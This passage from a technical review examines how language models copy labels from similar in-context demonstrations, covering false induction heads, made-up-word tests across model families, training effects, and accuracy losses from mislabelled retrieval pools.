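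Shi proves that the best network of rank r uses the r directions in which the inputs vary most and ignores the rest. A larger network uses the same directions and some less important ones. Suppose that the labels depend only on the first r directions, and that each of the M labels in a prompt contains a random error with variance σ². Increasing the rank to r′ then adds roughly

(r′ − r)(S + σ²) / M

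to the squared error of the prediction, where S is the variance of the correct labels. With 16 demonstrations, going from 8 directions to 16 adds half of S + σ². The extra directions carry nothing useful in this case, but they still let in errors from the prompt. If the labels do depend on those directions, the larger network also picks up information that the smaller one misses, and may do better overall.

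The second setting is a classification task. Each input has features that are either present or absent, and the label depends on whether two of them agree. The network has two layers and several attention heads, with the number of heads representing its size. The small network covers only the features that matter most often, while the large one covers all of them. When a task uses only the important features, both networks capture the signal, but the large one also takes in more noise. With two important features out of eight, the small network has four heads and the large one has eight. The large network then takes in twice as much noise, measured by the noise's average squared size.

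Neither setting includes a demonstration that closely resembles the test input, but a short calculation, which is not one of Shi's theorems, illustrates the effect of adding one to the first setting. After training on long prompts, the head gives about equal importance to each of the r directions it covers. The match between two identical inputs then averages r, while the match between two unrelated inputs averages zero, with a typical size of √r. An identical demonstration therefore has about 4 times the influence of an ordinary one when r is 16, and about 8 times when r is 64. Because a duplicate stands out more from chance resemblances when a network compares more features, copying from an identical example should increase with model size, at least in this setting.

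It's hard to say how far this theory carries over to language models. Its networks have no prior knowledge of particular labels, while in a real model a wrong label has to overcome that knowledge. The theory's label errors are also random, so they partly cancel out as demonstrations are added, but flipped labels all err in the same direction, and adding more usually strengthens their effect. Shi's flipped-label tests on Llama models fit the theory's prediction, but the results could equally be explained by larger models being better at learning the swap.

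Shi tested the idea more directly in a smaller experiment, adding an irrelevant sentence from a maths problem to film reviews and measuring attention between the labels and the two kinds of text in the last layer. Llama-2-13B attended mostly to the review, while Llama-2-70B attended to both. This agrees with the theory. It also goes against the idea that larger models attend more selectively, although it concerns how labels relate to their own inputs, not how the model matches demonstrations with the test input. The experiment also compares only two models.

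### Late heads that copy false labels

If attention heads carry wrong labels to the answer, disabling those heads should reduce the resulting errors. *Overthinking the Truth* describes an experiment that tests this. The researchers used the logit lens to get a prediction from every layer of 11 models, on prompts whose labels were either all correct or permuted by one fixed rule.

In the early layers, predictions were similar whether the prompt's labels were correct or permuted. Then, over a few middle layers, accuracy fell with permuted labels while it kept rising with correct ones. In GPT-J, this divergence happened between the 13th and 14th of its 28 layers on nearly every dataset.

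The next step was to disable parts of GPT-J after layer 16. Each layer contains attention heads and a feed-forward network. The feed-forward network can't move information from one position in the prompt to another.

| Disabled after layer 16 | Accuracy with permuted labels | Accuracy with correct labels |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 37.4% | 65.5% |
| Feed-forward networks | 38.0% | 65.8% |
| Attention heads | 47.6% | 64.5% |
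| Both | 47.7% | 64.0% |

Nearly all the improvement came from disabling attention heads, which did little harm when the labels were correct. GPT-J's answers were apparently better halfway through the model, then got worse as later heads brought in labels from the prompt.

The researchers looked for the heads responsible by scoring each one on how much more it attended to the labels of demonstrations in the same class as the test input than to other labels. They picked the five highest-scoring heads using an artificial task in which the model sorts words such as "beet" and "garlic" into plants, sports and animals. Disabling those five, about 1 percent of the model's heads, closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and permuted labels across 14 other datasets. Disabling five random heads had almost no effect. The five heads also strongly raised the score of the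 false labels they attended to, so the researchers named them false induction heads.

These are the clearest causal results on how wrong labels reach the answer, but they don't isolate label copying. The score rises with attention to any demonstration in the right class, not just the most similar one. Removing the five heads also left more than half of the accuracy gap.

The researchers saw the same pattern in models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters and found no sign that model size affected it. But disabling late layers helped some models much more than others. In GPT-NeoX, the largest model, it raised accuracy with permuted labels by less than one point.

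### Eight demonstrations with one label

Liu's experiment with eight "cat" demonstrations and a description of a dog shows a related failure. All six models scored 12 percent or less, compared with 51 to 86 percent when the prompt contained both labels equally often. This failure can occur even if the dog description doesn't resemble any of the demonstrations, because the shares in the similarity-weighted vote always sum to 1. When every demonstration is labeled "cat", "cat" gets the whole vote at any value of β. Only prior knowledge could produce the answer "dog", and in these models it was rarely strong enough.

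A demonstration's effect depended heavily on its position. In one test, replacing the last demonstration with a correctly labelled dog raised accuracy from 0 to 100 percent, but putting the same demonstration first had no effect.

Liu also replaced the labels with a mixture of nonsense words, such as "foo" and "vex". The models gave 42 to 67 percent of their probability to the nonsense words and less than 0.2 percent to "dog". Liu concludes that models treat the labels in a prompt as the full list of permitted answers, and that heads that copy one particular false label can't explain this result. The conclusion about the heads seems right. But "dog" would hardly have been a correct answer to a prompt with only nonsense labels, so answering with nonsense words may have been a sensible way to follow the format.

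To find where the model loses the correct answer, Liu applied the logit lens to Llama-3.2-1B. In layers 9 to 11, "dog" ranked above "cat" for nearly every dog description, even when all the demonstrations were labeled "cat". By layer 14, "dog" ranked below "cat" every time. Liu describes this as the model encoding the right answer and then overriding it, much like the late decline in *Overthinking the Truth*.

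This result needs caution for two reasons. First, the score covers only descriptions of dogs, so if the lens was biased towards the word "dog" in those layers, accuracy would be near-perfect even if the model had recognised nothing. The same test on descriptions of cats would show whether it was. Second, accuracy also fell to 49 percent in the comparison prompts with balanced labels, so something in the later layers lowers the score even without a misleading majority.

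Stronger evidence comes from activation patching, in which a model runs on one prompt with activity inserted from another. Liu ran Pythia-1B on the all-"cat" prompts and replaced the output of the attention heads in three of its 16 layers with output from balanced prompts that had the same test input. The average probability of "dog" rose from 0.048 to 0.431, close to the 0.443 it had with balanced prompts. Liu puts the recovery at 98.4 percent of the gap, with a confidence interval of 84 to 112 percent. The recovery depended on which layers were replaced, averaging only 18 percent over all possible sets of three.

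The inserted activity came from runs that had already used both labels, so the result shows where label information travels rather than which heads cause the failure. Disabling the heads that most favoured "cat" didn't restore the correct answer. It also lowered accuracy with balanced labels, which suggests these heads promote labels in general. In Llama-3.2-1B the effect was more spread out, and the best three layers recovered only 42 percent of the gap.

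### When the right label isn't in the prompt

Induction heads can only copy what is already in the prompt, so an account based purely on induction predicts that the model will always be wrong when the correct label never occurs in the demonstrations. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025) make this prediction their main objection to the account in *Mechanism of Task-oriented Information Removal in In-context Learning*. They found that accuracy drops when the correct label is missing but stays well above the level without demonstrations. In a similar case from Liu's experiments, with four animals as the possible answers and no demonstration labelled "dog", Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-8B still answered "dog" correctly 44 and 46 percent of the time, though Pythia-1B did so only 1 percent of the time.

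Cho and colleagues propose that demonstrations also help by filtering out information in the model's hidden state that the current task doesn't need. Given only "Donald Trump, label:", a model might answer "President" when the task is to give the person's gender, because its hidden state contains information for many possible tasks. They trained a filter that keeps only a small part of the hidden state. On film reviews, it raised the accuracy of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model from near zero to 88 percent without any demonstrations. They also identified "denoising heads", largely separate from the induction heads, that seem to do the filtering in ordinary prompts. Disabling these heads brought accuracy close to zero when the correct label was missing from the demonstrations.

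One reply is that induction is only part of the mechanism. Cho, Kato and colleagues had already found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, which scored 68.6 percent with four demonstrations and 50.7 percent with none. When they cut off all attention from the last position to the labels, the model still scored about 58 percent, so the demonstrations must also have improved its answers in other ways.

Another reply is to widen the idea of induction so that heads can copy something more abstract than a word. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies addition problems in which every answer in the prompt is off by one. The model first computes the ordinary sum, and certain heads then carry over the extra step from the demonstrations. Because these heads transfer an operation, the correct answer doesn't need to be in the prompt. *Beyond the Induction Circuit* (2025) reports something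 similar in small networks trained on artificial data. The most accurate one had two layers with eight heads each, and it attended mainly to the labels in the prompt even when the correct one wasn't among them. The networks failed on kinds of input that weren't in their training data, so they also relied on prior knowledge.

The objection matters less for label copying itself, because the wrong label is always in the prompt and induction can supply it. It is more useful for explaining why models sometimes don't copy the wrong label. If demonstrations also help a model apply its prior knowledge to the test input, the model can reach the correct answer without relying on the labels, and that answer competes with the planted wrong one.

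## Whether training matters more than size

Training, rather than size, might explain why some models copy more than others. Yang and colleagues compared 17 models and followed some of them through training. Several small models trained on a lot of text copied far less than a much larger one trained on little text, and one 7-billion-parameter model stopped preferring the copied answer partway through its training. But the answers in their test were made-up words, so it's uncertain how far the results apply to label copying.

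### A test with made-up words

Each prompt presents a small invented language, in which endings show whether a thing is small or big and whether there is one or many:

| Meaning | Word |
|---|---|
| small | dap-il |
| big | trum-or |
| one | fen-um |
| many | pab-nak |
| small, one | gib-il-um |
| small, many | vok-il-nak |
| big, one | zud-or-um |
| **big, many** | **wug-?** |

The actual prompts contain two examples of each kind, in random order. Every prompt uses new words and endings, so a model can't have learned them in training.

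The endings for "big" and "many" give the correct answer, wug-or-nak. Copying both endings from zud-or-um, the closest example, gives wug-or-um. The main measure is the copied answer's share of the probability of these two candidates:

P(copy) = P(wug-or-um) / (P(wug-or-um) + P(wug-or-nak)).

At 0.5, the two answers are equally likely. Yang and colleagues also checked how often the correct form was the most probable of the four possible combinations of endings (guessing would give 25 percent) and how often the model wrote the correct form without being given any candidates.

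It's debatable whether zud-or-um is the closest example, because it shares "big" with the new word but vok-il-nak shares "many". The model also writes from left to right, and in the complete examples "-or-" is always followed by "um", so an induction head could supply the wrong ending without comparing meanings. In a version with real Southern Quechua nouns, models seemed to favour any combination already in the prompt, and didn't consistently prefer the ending from the "closest" example.

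### Seventeen models

| Family | P(copy), from the smallest model to the largest |
|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.91 (410M), 0.75 (1.4B), 0.73 (2.8B), 0.83 (6.9B), 0.80 (12B) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.86 (0.5B), 0.49 (1.5B), 0.10 (3B), 0.02 (7B) |
| Qwen3 | 0.50 (0.6B), 0.09 (1.7B), 0.01 (4B), 0.00 (8B) |
| OLMo-2 | 0.58 (1B), 0.21 (7B), 0.16 (13B) |
| Gemma 3 | 0.09 (4B) |

Six models gave the copied answer at least 0.70 of the combined probability, eight gave it at most 0.30, and three were in between. Yang and colleagues conclude that size doesn't explain the grouping, because Pythia-12B copies while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma-3-4B don't.

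Training matters more than size in comparisons between families. Within a family, though, larger models seem to copy less. P(copy) falls steadily with size in Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, and only Pythia shows no steady trend.

P(copy) also doesn't measure how often a model copies. For the weakest models, it mostly compares two answers they would rarely give. Pythia-410M has the highest P(copy), 0.91, but when it wrote freely it produced the copied form on only 13 percent of prompts. More than half the time it wrote just one ending. Pythia-12B produced the copied form on 47 percent of prompts.

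The families differ greatly in training. Pythia-12B was trained on about 300 billion tokens. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), every Qwen3 model was trained on over 30 trillion tokens of general text and then on about 5 trillion tokens of higher-quality text. The *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 4 trillion training tokens for the 4-billion-parameter model, which was also trained to match another model's predictions.

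Multiplying parameters by training tokens gives a rough measure of the computation used to train each model. By this measure, Pythia-12B had the least training, although it is the largest of the three models. Qwen3-1.7B took about 16 times as much computation, and Gemma-3-4B about four times as much.

Comparing models of about the same size gives stronger evidence that training matters. Of the released models Yang and colleagues tested, 14 have roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters, and their P(copy) ranges from 0.00 in Qwen3-8B to 0.83 in Pythia-6.9B. The amount of training text can't explain all of this variation, because Comma scored 0.06 after about 1 trillion tokens, while Amber-7B scored 0.72 after 1.3 trillion. What the text contained, or some other part of the training, must have made the difference.

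### Which part of the prompt controls the answer

To find out what the models were relying on, Yang and colleagues stopped the last position in the prompt from attending to selected words. The words stayed in the prompt, and the rest of the model could still use them. They then measured how much this changed the log-probability margin of the correct answer over the copied one.

The researchers separately blocked the ending "um" in the closest example and the word "many" in the question, which they call the requested value. In Pythia-2.8B, blocking the ending raised the correct answer's margin over the copied one from −2.1 to 2.6. The copied answer had been about eight times as likely as the correct one, but now the correct answer was clearly more likely. In Qwen3-8B, blocking the requested value lowered the margin from 8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines had little effect in either model.

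The difference between the two effects shows which part of the prompt has more control:

D = |change after blocking the closest ending| − |change after blocking the requested value|.

D is positive in the tested Pythia models and negative in models that mostly give the correct answer. Removing the closest example from the prompt also made Pythia-1.4B and Pythia-2.8B prefer the correct answer, so the result doesn't depend on the blocking method.

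The copying models do use the question to some extent. In another test, Yang and colleagues replaced a model's internal representation of the requested value with one from a prompt for the other value. If the new request matched a combination shown in the prompt, the Pythia models wrote the right form 59 to 69 percent of the time. If the combination wasn't shown, they did so at most 8 percent of the time, compared with 26 percent for OLMo-2-7B and 91 percent for Qwen3-8B. So the Pythia models can use the request but usually can't produce a form that the prompt doesn't show, and they may copy instead.

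### How OLMo-2-7B changed during training

Developers sometimes release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different points in training. Comparing them keeps the model's size and design constant. The checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B show the following order:

| What the model could do | Tokens of training |
|---|---|
| Repeat the new word | 11 billion |
| Give the first ending from its definition | 76 billion |
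| Write combinations shown in the prompt | 224 billion |
| Give the second ending from its definition | 338 billion |
| Rely more on the requested value than on the closest ending | Between 336 and 630 billion |
| Rank the missing form first more often than chance | About 1.5 trillion |
| Write the missing form without candidates | About 3.6 trillion |

Most of these figures come from curves fitted to the checkpoints. The last two thresholds are low, since chance is 25 percent and the final one only required the model to write the right form on 15 percent of prompts. With a new set of prompts, accuracy passed chance slightly later, at about 1.8 trillion tokens.

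After 336 billion training tokens, OLMo-2-7B still favored the copied answer. Pythia-12B was trained on only 300 billion tokens, which may be part of why it copies.

But longer training doesn't always stop copying. OLMoE-1B-7B, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token, still favored the copied answer after training on 5 trillion tokens. OLMo-2-1B didn't stop copying during its main training run either. Small models may need much more training than large ones to stop copying, or may never stop.

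Not every model follows the order in the table. OLMo-3-7B and Comma also began to rely on the requested value before their accuracy passed chance, but in an older OLMo model, D stayed near zero until 2.3 trillion tokens, after accuracy had begun to rise. When Yang and colleagues replaced the word endings with short codes, OLMo-2-7B's accuracy passed chance at about 143 billion tokens, a tenth of the earlier figure. Control shifted at about the same time. The point at which a model stops copying therefore depends heavily on the task.

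Models learn to copy long before most of these changes. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, trained a model with 162 million parameters on 40 billion tokens and tested it on random sequences. Given the beginning of a sequence that had appeared earlier, the model had to repeat what came next. Its general prediction error levelled off after about 5 billion tokens, but copying remained poor until 10 billion and then improved suddenly at about 15 billion. Token count is only a rough measure of training progress, because models trained with different batch sizes reached similar accuracy after the same number of weight updates, even though some had seen up to four times as much text as others.

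### Exact copies in the training data

Ordinary text often repeats names and phrases, so a model can predict it better by looking back and copying. In *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025) tested whether such repetition helps in-context learning to form. They trained small GPT-2-type models from scratch on images. Each sequence had eight labelled images followed by one for the model to label, and in 90 percent of sequences the new image's class appeared among the eight.

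Models trained with other images of the test image's class in the context learned to classify new kinds of handwritten characters from demonstrations, but the ability was unstable and faded as training continued. The ability was stronger and more stable when the training contexts contained exact copies of the test image, and a single copy was enough. On three harder image datasets, only models trained with exact copies learned in context at all.

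Attaching labels to images and finding the matching image are useless without each other, so they are hard to learn separately. If the matching image is identical, it is easy to find, so the model can learn to attach labels first.

Zucchet, D'Angelo and colleagues (2025), in *The emergence of sparse attention*, found a similar effect in theory and in small transformers. Their models had to learn which tokens in a sequence mattered, and made little progress for a long time before improving suddenly. In a simplified model, the length of this initial period was roughly proportional to

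T√d / B,

where T is the length of the sequence, d is the number of dimensions in each input, and B is how often the relevant token occurs. Repeating it twice therefore halves the wait. In a more realistic transformer, doubling the repetition cut the wait by a little over 40 percent.

The sequences with exact copies closely resemble prompts with a planted identical example, except that copying the example's label is always correct during training. A model trained this way would probably copy a wrong label too, but Bratulić and colleagues didn't test this. In some experiments, they gave an image class the wrong label throughout a sequence and trained the model to repeat it. This helped in-context learning because the model could no longer rely on labels it had memorised.

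Training can also affect when a model copies labels. Gao and Gao trained a small transformer from scratch, and it developed the same kinds of label-matching heads as the language models they studied. But training had to penalise retrieving labels for the transformer to develop the signal that turns matching on only when labels repeat.

### Training models not to copy

Checkpoints show that copying changes during training, but not why. To look for the cause, Yang and colleagues continued training existing models on different kinds of text.

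The most direct approach was to discourage copying by penalising the ten attention heads in SmolLM2-360M that most favoured the copied answer for attending to the closest ending. Their attention to it fell from about a third to less than 1 percent. Yet in the two runs P(copy) was still 0.56 and 0.57, the closest ending still had more control than the requested value, and the model never wrote the correct form. Other heads presumably still carried the ending, and discouraging copying didn't teach the model to build the right answer.

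Practice at combining endings worked much better. The researchers replaced 3 percent of the training text with synthetic documents that define endings and then ask for combinations of them. The words and endings in these documents differed from those in the test. After 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of them from these documents, P(copy) in SmolLM2-1.7B fell from 0.82 to nearly zero. After 1 billion tokens, the model wrote the correct form on 99 percent of prompts, compared with about 1 percent after the same amount of ordinary text. Real passages that define a term and later use it made no difference.

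For SmolLM2-360M, training documents worked about equally well whether or not their questions required combinations missing from their examples. Practice at using definitions to answer questions seems to have been the important thing.

Pythia-1.4B, one of the models that copied, learned even faster when the researchers trained it directly on the task. After 50 updates, or about 1,600 prompts, it ranked the correct form first more than 90 percent of the time, so its size hadn't prevented it from learning the task. However, this training closely matched the test, and similar training of larger models didn't reliably improve other tasks that involve combining parts.

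### Training on similar examples

Training can also make copying more common. To study this, Malu, Malu and colleagues fine-tuned four models (trained them further on a particular task) with demonstrations in the prompt. In *Contrast Matters* (2026), they compare choosing those demonstrations at random, by similarity to the test input, or with a mixture of both. The models had 1 to 8 billion parameters, and the tasks were translation, database queries and semantic parsing, which turns sentences into formal commands.

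Each of the simple methods had a weakness. Models trained with random demonstrations gained little from a similar one at test time. Models trained only with similar demonstrations used them well, but in most settings did worse when nothing similar was available. They also became slightly more likely to copy an answer that had little to do with the test input.

One such model had to translate a sentence about adverse reactions in clinical trials into Lithuanian, but it repeated the prompt's translation of a sentence about the lactose in a tablet. Another, translating a sentence about the Iraq Study Group into Tamil, produced one about a prison fire, apparently because both sentences mentioned Iraq.

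The mixed method avoided these problems. Half its training prompts had random demonstrations, a quarter had only similar ones, and a quarter had random ones plus one chosen to favour similarity. Some of the random and similar prompts also contained a paraphrase of the test input with the correct answer. Models trained this way did well with both similar and unrelated demonstrations, and copied less as training went on.

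Malu and colleagues call this blind copying, and it is almost the opposite of label copying. To measure it, they shuffled the answers in a prompt that contained a paraphrase of the test input. They scored copying by the overlap between the model's output and the most similar answer not attached to the paraphrase. A model that copied the answer attached to the paraphrase, as in label copying, would usually score low. They regard copying that answer as proper in-context learning.

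Another problem with the score is that the other answers in the shuffled prompt include the correct translation. If a model ignored the demonstrations and translated well, its output would overlap with that answer and look like copying. This probably doesn't explain why models trained on similar demonstrations scored higher, because they had learned the translation task less well. But the experiment doesn't show whether mixed training reduces copying from the most similar demonstration.

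### From word endings to class labels

Unlike a test with a planted wrong label, the test with made-up words has only correct examples in the prompt, and the mistake is to copy from one that differs in an important respect. This is more like copying "negative" from "truly forgettable" to "truly mesmerizing". The prompt also contains all the information needed for the right answer. Prior knowledge doesn't help here, though it is often the main reason to reject a planted wrong label.

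The training experiments give direct evidence that the two abilities are separate. Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite real documents as exercises that define a label, term or rule and then ask a question about it. They fine-tuned SmolLM2-1.7B on these exercises and tested it on classification with made-up labels. Accuracy was more than 17 points higher on TREC and DBpedia, and nearly 4 points higher on Yahoo, than after training on the original documents. Accuracy was also higher on all three datasets when the labels exchanged meanings, but P(copy) on the word-ending test didn't change.

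The synthetic documents that nearly eliminated copying of word endings didn't help SmolLM2-1.7B with exchanged labels, where its accuracy fell by 3.2 points on film reviews and 1.5 on news topics. A model can therefore stop copying endings without getting better at using labels, or the other way around.

None of these tests planted a single wrong label. The exercises reward following the labels in the prompt, so they might make models more likely to copy a wrong one. They might also help models resist copying it. One type of exercise includes a wrong answer along with a rule that gives the right one, but the results don't separate its effect from the effects of the other types.

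Research on classification during training doesn't settle this either. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested checkpoints on 16 datasets. They used random labels to measure task recognition and symbols as labels to measure learning from demonstrations. The two scores often moved in opposite directions, which they interpret as competition between the abilities. In some models this happened more than half the time, but unrelated scores could move in opposite directions nearly as often by chance. The competition was generally weaker in larger Pythia models. The demonstrations were chosen at random, so the experiment has little bearing on copying from similar ones.

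These results are also hard to reconcile with the finding that copying grows with size when models don't recognise the task. In that experiment, the larger models were mostly newer and copied the most, whereas in the word-ending test, newer and more heavily trained models usually copied the least. Better training alone can't explain both results, but better use of the prompt might. It helps a model find the rule for word endings, but on an obscure classification task it may lead the model to copy the planted example's label.

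Planting a wrong label in the demonstrations given to the OLMo-2-7B checkpoints would test the effect of training more directly, since only the amount of training would vary. Running the same test on the four Qwen3 models would vary size while keeping the amount of training text constant.

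## What wrong labels in the prompt cost

Retrieval fills the prompt with the examples most similar to the test input, and a model is most likely to copy the labels of those examples. If some of the labels are wrong, a model that copies them gives wrong answers.

### Following the labels of retrieved examples

Long, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, tested whether predictions follow the labels of retrieved demonstrations. They ran four instruction-tuned models, including versions of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, on nine classification datasets with five demonstrations per prompt. In some prompts all five came from the test input's class, and in others all five came from different classes. The researchers chose the demonstrations either at random or by similarity. Every demonstration had its correct label.

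Demonstrations from other classes lowered accuracy, and those most similar to the test input lowered it more than random ones. On the datasets with only two labels, which are most of the nine, both kinds of prompt show the same wrong label five times, so a preference for frequent labels can't explain the difference. The published figures average all nine datasets and don't separate out the two-label ones, but similarity very probably matters. Retrieving demonstrations only from the correct class also helped Mistral and Llama 2 considerably more than ordinary retrieval did.

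The same study helps explain why wrong labels on random demonstrations often do little harm. Demonstrations can help a model answer with one of the permitted labels, and they can help it choose the right one. Random demonstrations mostly helped in the first way, and wrong labels hardly reduced that benefit. Retrieved demonstrations helped the model choose the right label much more than random ones did, and wrong labels mainly harm that choice.

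### When copying stops paying

A short calculation shows how much label noise a copying model can tolerate. It is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose there are two labels, and the nearest demonstration always belongs to the test input's class but has a wrong label with probability e. The model copies that label with probability c, and otherwise answers correctly with probability a. Then

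accuracy = c(1 − e) + (1 − c)a.

A copied label is right with probability 1 − e, so copying helps only while e is below 1 − a. The table uses c = 0.65, the estimate for GPT-J from the planted-example test. It compares a model with a = 0.74, a value from the same test, to a more accurate model that copies equally often.

| Label noise | Accuracy if a = 0.74 | Accuracy if a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91% | 98% |
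| 10% | 84% | 92% |
| 30% | 71% | 79% |
| 50% | 58% | 66% |
| Any, if the model never copies | 74% | 95% |

The gains and losses from copying cancel out at 26 percent label noise for the weaker model and at only 5 percent for the stronger one. A better classifier gains less from copying correct labels and loses more from copying wrong ones, unless it also copies less, as some capable models seem to do when a single planted label is wrong.

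Real neighbours are less similar to the test input than a planted copy is, so c is probably lower in practice. A lower c shrinks both the gain and the loss but doesn't change the break-even point. Imperfect retrieval does lower it. If the nearest demonstration belongs to the right class only 90 percent of the time, the weaker model's break-even point falls from 26 to 20 percent.

### A pool with wrong labels

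Bodner (2026), in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, directly measured the harm from a noisy pool. The study tested typed decision models, which take a text and a fixed list of options and return a probability for each option. Most of the experiments used TypeSafe's Jev 1.13. Bodner, the sole author, is an independent researcher with no ties to the companies whose models the study covers. AI agents ran the analyses.

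For each test input, a program found the 20 most similar examples in a pool with 100 examples per class. It showed the model at most three of these per label, inside the descriptions of the options. The main test used three public datasets: CLINC150 (requests to a digital assistant, in 150 classes), LEDGAR (contract clauses, in 25 classes) and MetaTool (choosing one of 20 software tools).

Bodner then gave part of the pool wrong labels. Uniform noise used any other class, while confusable noise used one of the three classes most similar to the true one. Examples from a clean pool raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points over a request without examples. Wrong labels reduced that gain (all figures are percentage points of accuracy):

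| Share of the pool mislabelled | Loss from uniform noise | Loss from confusable noise | Confusable pool compared with no examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.8 | +8.1 |
| 30% | 3.9 | 7.0 | +0.7 |
| 50% | 10.2 | 19.3 | −9.4 |

The rows for 10 and 50 percent leave out LEDGAR, so they are not exactly comparable with the middle row. At 30 percent confusable noise, the examples were no longer clearly better than none, because the 90 percent interval for their remaining 0.7-point advantage runs from −1.5 to +2.9.

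These losses are much smaller than the calculation above suggests. A model that copied only the nearest label, with c = 0.65, would lose nearly 20 points at 30 percent noise. Jev was given several neighbours, and the correctly labelled ones presumably outweighed many of the errors.

However, the limit of three examples per label may have made confusable noise more harmful. Suppose all 20 neighbours truly belong to the test input's class and 30 percent have confusable labels. On average, 14 labels are right and the other six are split among the three similar classes, two to each. The limit keeps only three of the 14 right labels, so the right label leads each wrong one by only three to two. Uniform noise would scatter the six errors over many classes, usually one to each.

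Noise did the most harm on inputs where the model had low confidence. Confusable noise at 30 percent lowered the score by 15.5 points on inputs where Jev's top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and by 5.3 points where it was above 0.8. This fits the idea that models follow labels more when their own prediction is weak.

### Other models

Bodner repeated the test with 30 percent confusable noise on six other decision models and one chat model, gpt-6-luna:

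| Model | Clean examples compared with none | Loss from the noise | Noisy examples compared with none |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.13 | +7.7 | 7.0 | +0.7 |
| Perplexity Decider v1.2 | +4.0 | 4.4 | −0.4 |
| Perplexity Decider Flash | −14.5 | 4.5 | −19.1 |
| OpenAI Decisions | +7.2 | 7.0 | +0.2 |
| Microsoft-Decision-1 | +3.2 | 10.7 | −7.5 |
| Liquid d1-ultra | +1.1 | 29.0 | −27.9 |
| Kev-4B | +5.6 | 20.2 | −14.5 |
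| gpt-6-luna (MetaTool only) | +12.2 | 11.7 | +0.5 |

The six other decision models lost 12.6 points on average. That average depends heavily on d1-ultra and Kev-4B, and the median is about 9. Noise also hurt every model on four new datasets that language models wrote for the study, so the effect isn't limited to benchmarks the models may have seen in training.

Four of the six models did clearly worse with noisy examples than with none. One of them, Decider Flash, also did badly with clean examples, so noise isn't the main reason for its drop. On a set of invented lease clauses, its accuracy was 98.9 percent without examples, 28.0 percent with three correctly labelled ones, and 96.9 percent when the same three had wrong labels. This is the opposite of what label copying would produce, and Bodner has no explanation for it.

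The main experiments don't vary model size, so they can't show whether wrong labels hurt larger models more. A small side test compared two Qwen2.5 models on 120 bank customers' questions from 20 classes. Wrong labels on the three nearest examples lowered accuracy by 6.7 points for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 14.2 points for the 1.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger model was also more accurate without examples and gained more from correct ones. On a set of consumer complaints, the wrong labels hurt neither model.

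### A message about Google Pay

One of Bodner's examples comes from Banking77, a set of bank customers' messages in 77 classes. The message is "Top up on my Google Pay isn't working." Jev gave these probabilities:

| What the request contained | Jev's first choice | Probability of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | Top-up failed (68%) | 30% |
| Three similar messages, correctly labelled | Apple Pay or Google Pay (99%) | 99% |
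| The same three messages with wrong labels | Pending top-up (82%) | 1% |

The three wrong labels were "pending top-up", "contactless not working" and "passcode forgotten". The nearest message was labeled "pending top-up", so Jev's answer is consistent with label copying. But Jev may have chosen that label because it fits a message about topping up better than the other two do.

Bodner drew this request at random from the 55, out of 800, that Jev got wrong without examples, right with correctly labeled examples, and wrong again when the three nearest examples had wrong labels. More often, on 222 requests, Jev was right both without examples and with correctly labeled ones, but wrong when the three nearest had wrong labels. Over all 800, accuracy was about 83 percent without examples, 94 percent with correct labels and 60 percent with the wrong ones.

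### Deleting an example or relabelling it

Changing a correct label to a wrong one takes away support for the right answer and adds support for another. To separate these effects, Bodner used 1,057 test inputs whose requests contained exactly three examples with the right label. These came from LEDGAR, MetaTool and MASSIVE, a set of requests to a voice assistant in 60 classes. Bodner deleted one, two or all three of the examples, or kept them and changed their labels. Jev's accuracy was 95.3 percent before any change and fell as follows:

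| Examples changed | Deleted | Each given a different wrong label | All given the same wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 93.5% | 91.1% | (not applicable) |
| Two | 89.8% | 80.3% | 74.2% |
| Three | 75.9% | 48.3% | 28.1% |

Averaged over the three rows, deleting examples lowered the score by 13.1 points less than giving them different wrong labels.

The damage grows quickly as more of the correct examples are mislabelled. In an earlier run with 1,049 other inputs, mislabelling one, two and all three of the correct examples lowered the score by 2.9, 11.4 and 38.2 points, respectively. One wrong label has little effect while two correct ones remain, but after the third change no example supports the right answer.

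Even deleting the last correct example lowered accuracy by 13.9 points, compared with 3.8 for deleting the second. The resulting 75.9 percent was worse than the score of about 88 percent that Jev reached on these inputs without any examples. The remaining neighbours all had other labels and probably biased Jev towards those classes, much as neighbours from the wrong classes did in the experiment by Long and colleagues.

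### Copying or the majority label?

The last row of the deletion table helps to separate copying from the effect of the majority label. Jev's accuracy fell by 67.2 points when all three examples had the same wrong label. Losing the three correct examples accounts for 19.4 of those points. Giving each example a different wrong label lowered accuracy by another 27.6 points, although this adds only one example to each of three wrong classes. Giving all three the same wrong label accounts for the remaining 20.2 points.

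Label copying is a plausible explanation for the 27.6 points. The 20.2 points reflect how often a label occurs, and Bodner treats this extra drop as a form of majority-label bias. Averaged over prompts with two and three changed examples, the extra drop was 13.8 points in Jev and ranged from 2.8 to 10.1 points in the six other decision models on the same data.

The two explanations overlap, because a model that copies from several similar examples will naturally favour a label that several of them share. Bodner fitted a formula of this kind to Jev's answers. It resembles the similarity-weighted vote but adds the model's own opinion:

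score of label y = 0.37 log p(y) + 1.92 log(0.02 + the sum of exp(13.9(sᵢ − 1)) over the examples labelled y).

Here p(y) is the probability Jev gives the label without examples, and sᵢ is the similarity of example i to the test input. Under this formula, a label's odds can be up to about eight times as high with three equally similar examples as with one.

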